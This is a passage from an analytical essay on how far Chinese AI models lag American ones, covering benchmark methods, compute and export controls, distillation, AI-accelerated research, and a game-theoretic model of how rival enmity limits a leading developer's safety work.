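| Whether the questions are public | Open-weight models, first half of 2026 | 4–6 months (public) | 8–10 months (private) |
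| When two scores count as equal | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months (not clearly worse) | 6 months (strictly higher) |
| Which day to count to | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.7 months (first sale) | 3.1 months (3 December) |

The results in the first three rows have a common cause. Chinese models do best on well-known tests of mathematics, web design and short programming tasks, and worse on unfamiliar problems and long documents. For instance, on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Mozilla lists 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An index made mostly of well-known tests will therefore show a short lag. Indexes that show different lags can each be accurate about what they measure, so averaging them would not give a truer answer.

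The estimated lag depends on the rule for deciding when one model has matched another's score. Epoch AI used a lenient rule when it found that open-weight models were four months behind on average. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright raised the average lag to six months. Four months is therefore an estimate of how small the lag could plausibly be, while six months is closer to a best guess.

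Release dates also don't count the time companies spend using their models privately. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1. If so, Anthropic had it at least a month before the public did, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 52-day lag at launch would rise to about three months. We would then have to subtract however long Moonshot's staff had used Kimi K3.1 Pro before its release.

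Many estimates use open-weight models as a proxy for all Chinese models. This proxy was poor in earlier years, when some of the best open-weight models were American. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at release. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, less than half its average for China, though the two calculations may also have used different matching rules.

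In the spring of 2026, using open-weight models to stand in for Chinese ones made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro was the American model with the closest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to both Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max. The substitution may matter again now that Qwen4-Max is closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, so open-weight models as a group no longer make China look closer than it is.

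None of these estimates accounts for efficiency. Two models can get the same score even if one needs much more hardware, and the country with the more efficient model can run more copies of it on the same hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. The Nightly reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 so that it could keep serving existing ones.

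CAISI did find DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. But a company can set a low price to win customers, so price is weak evidence of how much hardware a model needs. Leaving out efficiency probably makes China look closer than it is in a race to run many AI researchers. The omission matters less to a customer who pays by the token.

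### Which figure to use

The Artificial Analysis figures are the better guide for an American company deciding what to charge. By those figures, China was about two months behind when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and three months behind in early December. Moonshot's lower price adds to the pressure on American companies. It charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, according to Fortune, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5.

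General ability on unfamiliar problems is a better guide to the race to automate AI research. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, and GLM-5.2 was six months behind in CAISI's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the gap. If the ECI lag shrank in the same proportion as the Progress Index lag, K3.1 Pro was about three months behind at launch and a little over four in early December. The lag would probably be several months longer on private tests, so four to eight months is a reasonable range for December 2026.

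A leader planning its safety work needs to know how long its rivals will take to catch up. The July forecasts of 6.6 to 12.5 months now look somewhat too long, at least for everyday usefulness. Moonshot passed Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index 4.5 months after Anthropic released it, so a leader that had counted on nine months would have had only half that time.

Governments preparing for misuse need to know the lag in the particular skill they fear, measured to the day the weights become public, because anyone can then run the model without a company watching how they use it. GLM-5.2's lag of about four months in cybersecurity is the most useful figure of this kind, although Kimi K3's failures on the hardest attacks show that an average can hide important limits. Lambert argues in Interconnects that three, six and nine months are all very little time to prepare.

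### The two gaps side by side

The table compares the second-placed American company with the best Chinese model that has a comparable score. Each gap is measured backward from the date shown.

| Measure and date | Second American company | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 16 June 2026 | 1.8 months (Anthropic) | 6.9 months (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| ECI, 13 August 2026 | 2.1 months (OpenAI) | 5.3 months (Kimi K3) |
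| Artificial Analysis, 3 December 2026 | 0.8 months (OpenAI) | 3.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

In every row, China's lag is between 2.5 and 4 times as long as that of the second American company. The last row is the least exact, because it compares an American figure from Artificial Analysis' main index with a Chinese one from its Progress Index. Private tests would probably widen the difference, since Chinese models in particular lag further behind on them.

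China compares much better with American companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, Kimi K3's ECI score of 157.3 was level with Google's best and slightly above those of xAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI were each other's closest rivals, with Google and Kimi's Beijing developer about equally close behind them. Google moved ahead again in the autumn, at least on the Artificial Analysis index.

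In the Armstrong model, China would replace the second American company as the limit on how careful the leader could be only if its enmity were at least 2.5 to 4 times as great. This assumes that these gaps are a fair guide to how long each rival needs to catch up.

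## Whether the two gaps will widen or narrow

Whether each gap widens or narrows depends on how fast the leader improves and how easily others can follow. The leader's pace comes mostly from computing power and, increasingly, from its own AI models. Followers need chips too, but copying can save them much of the leader's work.

### Computing power

Developers use AI chips to train models, run them for customers and test new ideas. Researchers often count chips in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. To convert another chip, they divide its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). These shares are based on where the machines are, so China's share leaves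 out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Single sites differ even more. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, based partly on satellite images of its cooling equipment. In November 2026, Epoch AI calculated that this was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

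Horinger reached its present size in August 2026. Google had an AI data centre that big, then the world's largest, in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record-holders. So Horinger was two years behind in hardware, while Chinese models were only months behind. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. The American record passed that size by February 2025, so Horinger would then be at least three years behind. China may have larger sites, but this one is probably a fair indication of the scale.

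Computing power separates the American companies much less than it separates the United States from China. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several companies have held the record. A company short of chips can also rent them from a competitor. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which xAI owns.

Huawei cannot close the gap with its own chips soon. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data, and China still makes little of it. Epoch AI compared how much usable memory Huawei and Nvidia will have and how much computing each company gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two ratios gives a rough comparison of the total computing power of their chips.

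| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei is gaining on memory but losing ground on chip quality. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip made this way won't arrive until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

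China's supply therefore depends heavily on US export controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China three million H200s, which are less advanced than Nvidia's newest chips, would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but is equally fast, so three million of them would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

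The controls were still in force in late November 2026, when Ahmed listed them among the main pressures on Chinese developers. They may not last, because governments can bargain over them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended an earlier resumption of Nvidia sales as a concession to get Chinese supply-chain materials moving again.

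Chinese chips also come with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few more years. According to SemiAnalysis, using Huawei chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and in December 2026 TechNode reported that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

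China's lag has not grown the way its disadvantage in computing power alone would predict. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open-weight ones, since the closed models' makers had much more computing power. He suggests that the open-weight developers have plenty of talent and enough chips. He also points out that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for many customers, so a chip shortage may limit a Chinese company's sales before it limits the quality of its models.

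Lambert still expects American companies to draw clearly ahead. They can learn from customers who use their models as agents at work, and he thinks Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money first, perhaps in late 2026. The shortage would affect their models three to nine months later. A trailing American company that loses its investors would have the same problem.

### Copying

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many tasks and trains its own model on the answers. Its model can gain skills that the stronger model's maker spent heavily to develop. But a follower can't distil a model it has no access to, so distillation alone always leaves it somewhat behind.

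OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Records like these can show that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but not how much worse the resulting models would have been without them.

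Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese companies keep up on benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and that restricting it won't decide who is ahead. The crackdown that Ahmed described in November will test this. If distillation is the main reason that Chinese companies keep up, their lag should grow noticeably during 2027. If the lag stays the same, Lambert is probably right, although developers may instead have found ways around the crackdown.

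Chinese developers usually publish how they built their open-weight models, and American companies can use those ideas too. The leading American companies reveal less about their own training, so publication at the frontier probably helps these American companies at least as much as it helps their Chinese rivals.

Much of the most valuable knowledge is unpublished. When METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". An engineer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI takes some unpublished knowledge along and may not have to move. Taking it to Moonshot would probably require moving to another country, and might lead to legal trouble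 under US export rules.

Theft can cross borders more easily. A spy who copies a model's weights immediately gives the follower a model as good as the leader's, but the follower needs enough chips to run it and may not know how to build the next one. A stolen training recipe is more useful in the long run, but the follower has to pay for the training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that if an American company soon trains an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

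Most of these channels work better inside one country. American companies hire from the same pool of researchers, buy from the same chipmakers and often raise money from the same investors, who hear about several companies' plans. Distillation and espionage are the main exceptions. An American company caught doing either could be sued in an American court, which is much less of a threat to a company in Beijing. Copying keeps both gaps short, but China depends more on the channels that American companies and the US government are trying to close.

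### AI that does AI research

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimates come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

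METR spent 11 weeks studying how much this sped up Anthropic's progress. It examined internal test results, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

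The estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits METR's figures, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%. They all now think AI that can replace a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

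There is good reason to doubt that the acceleration will continue so smoothly, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with answers that a computer can check, while research also requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's, Claude's was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026 (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

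Thomas Kwa of METR argues that faster coding can't speed up research much if the rest of the work stays slow. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher's output would only double.

Estimates of how much faster staff must work to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. Anthropic's estimate was roughly 40 times.

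OpenAI's experience is just as mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

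So far, the acceleration has not put any American company clearly ahead. In September 2025, Anthropic was 5.5 months behind OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If Anthropic had doubled its pace in October while OpenAI's stayed the same, Anthropic would have gained about 11 months on OpenAI by the following September and taken a clear lead. Instead, OpenAI was slightly ahead. OpenAI must have sped up too, unless Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than METR thinks or mostly very recent.

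### How a lead of weeks could become decisive

Suppose a leader is 1.5 months ahead and its AI models double its pace. If the follower's pace stays the same, the lead grows by one month of normal progress every month. After half a year, the lead is 7.5 months of normal progress, five times what it was.

If the follower's pace also doubles when it reaches the same level 1.5 months later, the leader then stays three months of normal progress ahead. The follower can still cover that distance in 1.5 months because it now moves twice as fast. If both moved at ten times the normal pace, a 1.5-month lead would equal 15 months of normal progress. A leader that far ahead might be able to stop the follower from ever catching up, for instance by attracting most of the available money and chips or, if it were willing, by sabotaging the follower's systems.

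A lag measured in months grows only if something prevents the follower from speeding up as the leader did. A shortage of chips could do that, since AI researchers and their experiments both need them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. At that rate, computing for a hundred researchers would cost about $840 million a year. The richest American companies could afford this, but a Chinese developer might be unable to get enough chips even if it had the money. A speedup that depends on chips is therefore more likely to lengthen China's lag than the second American company's.

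A leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers. Rivals then couldn't distil it, and customers couldn't use it to speed up their own work.

Several things could keep a short lead from becoming decisive. The leader might need physical resources that AI can't provide quickly, such as new chips and power stations, or its experiments might take too long however fast its AI thinks. Rivals may reach the same acceleration within weeks, as OpenAI seems to have done, and staff or spies may pass on the methods. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts this but allows that bottlenecks may still appear. A deliberate slowdown would also keep a lead from becoming decisive, and Anthropic's own policy may soon force the company to consider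 what to do. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already met that threshold.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap in ability

A lag in months doesn't reveal how much better the leader's model is. One way to find out is to use the task lengths that METR measures in human working time. If the longest task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can do tasks that are longer by this factor:

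factor = 2^(*L*/*d*)

According to The Next Web, the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. The table also shows what would happen if it fell to two months.

| Task length doubles every | Lag of 1.5 months | Lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.7 | 8.0 |

If progress speeds up and both followers stay the same number of months behind, China would fall much further behind in ability than the second American company. Suppose the leader's AI can do a task that takes a person 16 hours. At the current pace, a Chinese company six months behind could do a task of nearly six hours, and the second American company, 1.5 months behind, could do one of about 12 hours. If the length of task AI can do doubled every two months instead, the Chinese company could do only a two-hour task, and the second American company could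 do one of nine and a half hours.

Something like this has already happened. The best ECI score began to rise faster when the first reasoning models came out. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, also began to grow 40% faster in late 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

These factors are only approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal factors are a better guide above 30 minutes, where tasks get harder for AI fairly steadily with each doubling in length.

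AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times Google's. This difference wouldn't affect the table if task lengths doubled just as fast in real work, but Naam found that from June to October OpenAI's grew much more slowly than projected, so the middle row may be too high for everyday research. METR's own researchers also think such abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) discuss in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

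A leader deciding whether to pause still needs to know the lag in months, but when progress is faster, the leader gives up more ability with each month it waits.

### What would make China the closer rival

To become the leading American company's closest rival, a Chinese company would have to overtake the second-place American one. Overtaking Google or xAI would not be enough while OpenAI and Anthropic stay within a month or two of each other.

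The best Chinese open-weight models were 130 days behind in January 2025 and 64 days behind in November 2026, counting from the day their weights were released. If the lag kept shrinking at this rate, it would not reach the eight days that separated OpenAI from Anthropic in mid-November until spring 2028. This trend is a weak basis for a forecast, and by then AI may be doing most of the research at the leading companies.

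China could catch up sooner if the United States allowed large sales of advanced chips and American progress slowed at the same time. The slowdown would give Chinese companies time to close the gap, and more chips would help them use that time well. If AI research keeps accelerating, selling chips might only stop China from falling further behind.

Trouble among the American companies could also change which rival is closest to the leader. If OpenAI or Anthropic lost its investors, or if a US law slowed some developers but not the leader, the second American company could fall several months behind. Google would then probably take second place. China would become the closest rival only if Google also fell behind, as it did on the ECI in the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 matched it.

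The quickest way for China to catch up would be theft. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the leading American company's best unreleased model, a Chinese developer with the chips to run it could overtake every other American company in a day. To keep that position, the developer would also have to build the model's successor, which would require the training recipe and far more computing power than China has now.

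## How hostile the rivals are and what each could lose

The best Chinese developer is further behind than the second American company, but it could still put more pressure on the leader if it dreaded the leader's success more. The Armstrong model measures this dread as enmity, the largest risk of disaster that a follower would accept to win the race itself rather than let the leader win safely. A company with an enmity of 0.1 would accept a risk of up to 10%.

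Nobody has measured how hostile real AI developers are to their rivals. But people in the United States and China have written about what they fear, which gives some idea of who would take larger risks and why.

### What a company could lose

A company that falls behind first loses customers, whom it can often win back. Losing its investors is more serious, because the sums are so large. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, supposes that Google's owner Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest $4 trillion to $9 trillion over five years. At the upper figure, a 10% return would mean profits of $900 billion a year, which he thinks would take about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue. If the revenue fell short, Google could fall back on advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business, so they have more reason to fear falling behind.

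Ferguson, a historian, compares the leading American AI companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a huge, new, unregulated market. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave more than 50 large organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Ferguson sees this as a threat to Anthropic's rivals, because it showed major customers how powerful the model was. The limited release also kept a dangerous hacking tool off general sale, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. But if OpenAI also saw the release as a threat, a safety measure may have made the rivalry worse.

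Commercial losses alone would hardly justify a large risk of disaster. An executive whose competitor built safe and very powerful AI would still be alive and probably rich. An enmity of 0.25 would mean that the executive preferred a one-in-four chance of disaster to that outcome.

Distrust could raise the figure. Anthropic exists partly because OpenAI's speed alarmed some of its researchers, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Somebody who thinks a competitor is reckless, or would use powerful AI to seize control, has a reason to race besides money. A founder who thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of at least 0.2, even with no interest in profit or fame.

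### The case that China is the rival that matters

States can lose more than companies can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person, and to do the work of billions of scientists. Whoever has it could then make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade.

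Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead would mean. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, or even a few months if AI improved itself fast enough. He thinks the leader could even destroy an opponent's nuclear forces by finding its submarines and mobile launchers and shooting down any remaining missiles.

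Aschenbrenner also fears the Chinese political system. Dictators have always had to worry that their soldiers and police might turn against them, but robots could be perfectly obedient. He argues that superintelligence could let the Chinese Communist Party make its rule permanent and impose its will on other countries.

His last argument is that a leader might need to pause for six months at a critical point to make sure its AI is under control. A two-year lead would leave time for this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". He considers an early treaty unrealistic, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. He therefore argues that the United States should get far enough ahead that China knows it can't win, and then offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

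In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. If China got enough chips, both countries would have such AI. He thought China could then take a commanding lead even with models no better than America's, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If export controls kept China from getting them, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while and might make their lead last.

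Amodei's position has since become more complicated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he listed export controls among several policies that safety advocates had pursued so far, and wrote that these were not enough. In September, he called for a slower pace and for working with China, while describing the country as a "grave danger". A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it this way.

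Anthropic wants the United States to have a longer lead over China. Ferguson reports that in May 2026 the company urged American policymakers to "lock in a 12-24 month lead." It argued that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have had mixed success. He expected China to compete by building more data centres than the United States and stealing American algorithms. China has not built more data centres, largely because it is short of chips, but theft is still a serious possibility.

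The argument depends most on whether a lead in AI would become military dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would outweigh factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. He adds that if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them all, the United States might not be able to control it. One reply to the first objection is that the advantage might grow if AI research accelerates. The second objection is harder to answer, and it applies to every country.

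Aschenbrenner's argument about safety also has a gap. A two-year lead over China would not give the leading American company two years for safety work if another American company were six weeks behind. The country could use its lead for safety work only if the American companies slowed down together. His reasoning about close races therefore applies at least as strongly to the race between American companies.

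### Whether China is in the same race

The opposing case is that Americans have largely imagined China's part in a race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University has argued along these lines for years. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, cites a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the point that both a race and mere talk of one can be dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Ó hÉigeartaigh's later work on race rhetoric concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. They agree that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were racing.

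*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the central point that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. On this view, the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke make the same claim in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's top leaders had not made it a national priority.

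China's official plans support this. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's most detailed AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to offset an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only that China will explore its "development paths". Transformer also notes that the government hasn't pooled the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

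Translation adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term translated as AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI". Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable systems that serve goals such as higher factory output, whether or not they match human intelligence.

Spending supports the same conclusion. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made capital investments of at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate for China is $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers from China's calm that its government does not expect superintelligence, because a government that did would worry much more about being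 one or two years behind.

These are good reasons to doubt that the Chinese state was racing to superintelligence in early 2026, but weaker reasons to stop worrying about China as a rival.

China may spend less because it can't get the chips. Luong leaves open whether China prefers its approach or was forced into it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies, because they have less money and fewer advanced chips. If the chip shortage explains their approach, their priorities could change as soon as they could get more chips.

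Governments can also change their minds. Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024 that China was not yet trying hard, and expected it to start once AI's power became obvious. He compared China to Google, which seemed far behind when ChatGPT came out but was competing seriously a year and a half later. Much of the evidence about China's plans predates the summer and autumn of 2026, when models improved quickly and Chinese companies came closer to the frontier.

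Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they want to build AGI, as Transformer acknowledges. Moonshot's models came within months of the frontier without a national project behind them. A leader deciding how long to test a model has to consider what these companies can do, whatever the government plans.

China could also gain on the United States through wide adoption, by putting slightly weaker AI into more factories. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, general-purpose technologies and long-term economic growth have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A contest over adoption would give an American company little reason to skip safety tests on its next model, because being first to the frontier would matter less.

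Several critics worry that talk of a race could create one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if it believes the United States is racing. President Trump has given China some reason to believe this with statements such as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the United States has not acted consistently, since it has also loosened export controls on advanced chips to China.

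### How an American victory looks from China

Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe what Americans have to fear from a Chinese victory. In the Armstrong model, China's enmity toward the United States matters more than those fears while an American company leads, but Western writers have published much less about China's enmity.

Ferguson thinks Beijing must feel very insecure, because the United States is likely to reach superintelligence first and openly aims for global dominance in AI. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote an article on national security calling for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. Ferguson considers Chen's fear rational.

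There is some hostility among Chinese engineers as well. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, published in September 2026 and that spread widely in China. Liu imagines one future in which AI makes everyone better off and another in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for themselves. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He expects AI to surpass him at his speciality within a year, but he keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build it anyway.

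Liu is only one researcher, but he complains about companies hoarding AI, not about American military power. Many people in San Francisco have the same worry about their own competitors. This suggests that a Chinese company's hostility may be partly commercial and ideological, like an American company's, and weaker than a Chinese security official's. On the American side, Amodei similarly calls DeepSeek's staff "smart, curious researchers" and objects to the government they answer to.

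For now, Chinese companies make most decisions about how quickly to release a model. If the government took over those decisions, the people making them would probably be more hostile to their rivals.

### How much more hostile China would have to be

When the leader has several rivals, the one with the smallest ratio of distance to enmity limits its safety. If dropping all safety work would save the leader *T* months, a rival that is *L* months behind with enmity *e* sets this limit:

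limit = *L* / (*T* × *e*)

Suppose the second American company is 1.5 months behind and the best Chinese developer is six months behind. The limit is then 1.5/(*T* × *e*) for the American rival and 6/(*T* × *e*) for the Chinese rival, where *e* is each rival's own enmity. Because *T* is the same for both, the Chinese rival has the lower limit, and so sets the one that applies, only if its enmity is more than four times the American rival's.

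Enmity in this model can't exceed 1, the level at which a developer thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the other American company's enmity is above 0.25, it puts more pressure on the leader than even a Chinese developer with an enmity of 1 would.

The result depends heavily on China's lag.

| China's lag | How many times greater China's enmity must be | American rival's enmity above which China can't set the limit |
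|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 months | 2.7 | 0.38 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 months | 5.3 | 0.19 |

If China is three months behind, it needs only twice the American rival's enmity to set the limit, which is possible unless the American rival's enmity is above 0.5. Artificial Analysis' figures put China about three months behind in early December 2026, but they also put OpenAI less than a month behind, so China would again need almost four times OpenAI's enmity.

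In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reported in July that the American lead over China seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. If China were also 1.5 months behind, the more hostile rival would set the limit.

To see how much safety is at stake, suppose *T* is ten months and China's enmity is 0.9.

| American rival's enmity | Limit from American rival | Leader's safety, China 6 months behind | Leader's safety, China 3 months behind |
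|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, China sets the limit, so halving its lag halves the leader's safety. In the third row, China sets the limit only if it is three months behind. In the last row, the American rival sets the limit either way, so China's progress makes no difference.

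*T* still matters, though. If it were only five months, a Chinese developer six months behind would set no limit, but the American rival could.

### How distrust changes the result

The American rival's enmity could easily be below 0.25 if the rival trusted the leader. But in the model, the rival correctly judges how safe the leader's AI is. If the rival underestimates that safety, letting the leader win becomes less attractive, which has the same effect as higher enmity.

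Suppose a follower with enmity *e* thinks the leader's AI is only a fraction *k* as likely to work safely as it really is. The follower then behaves as if its enmity were:

effective enmity = 1 − *k* × (1 − *e*)

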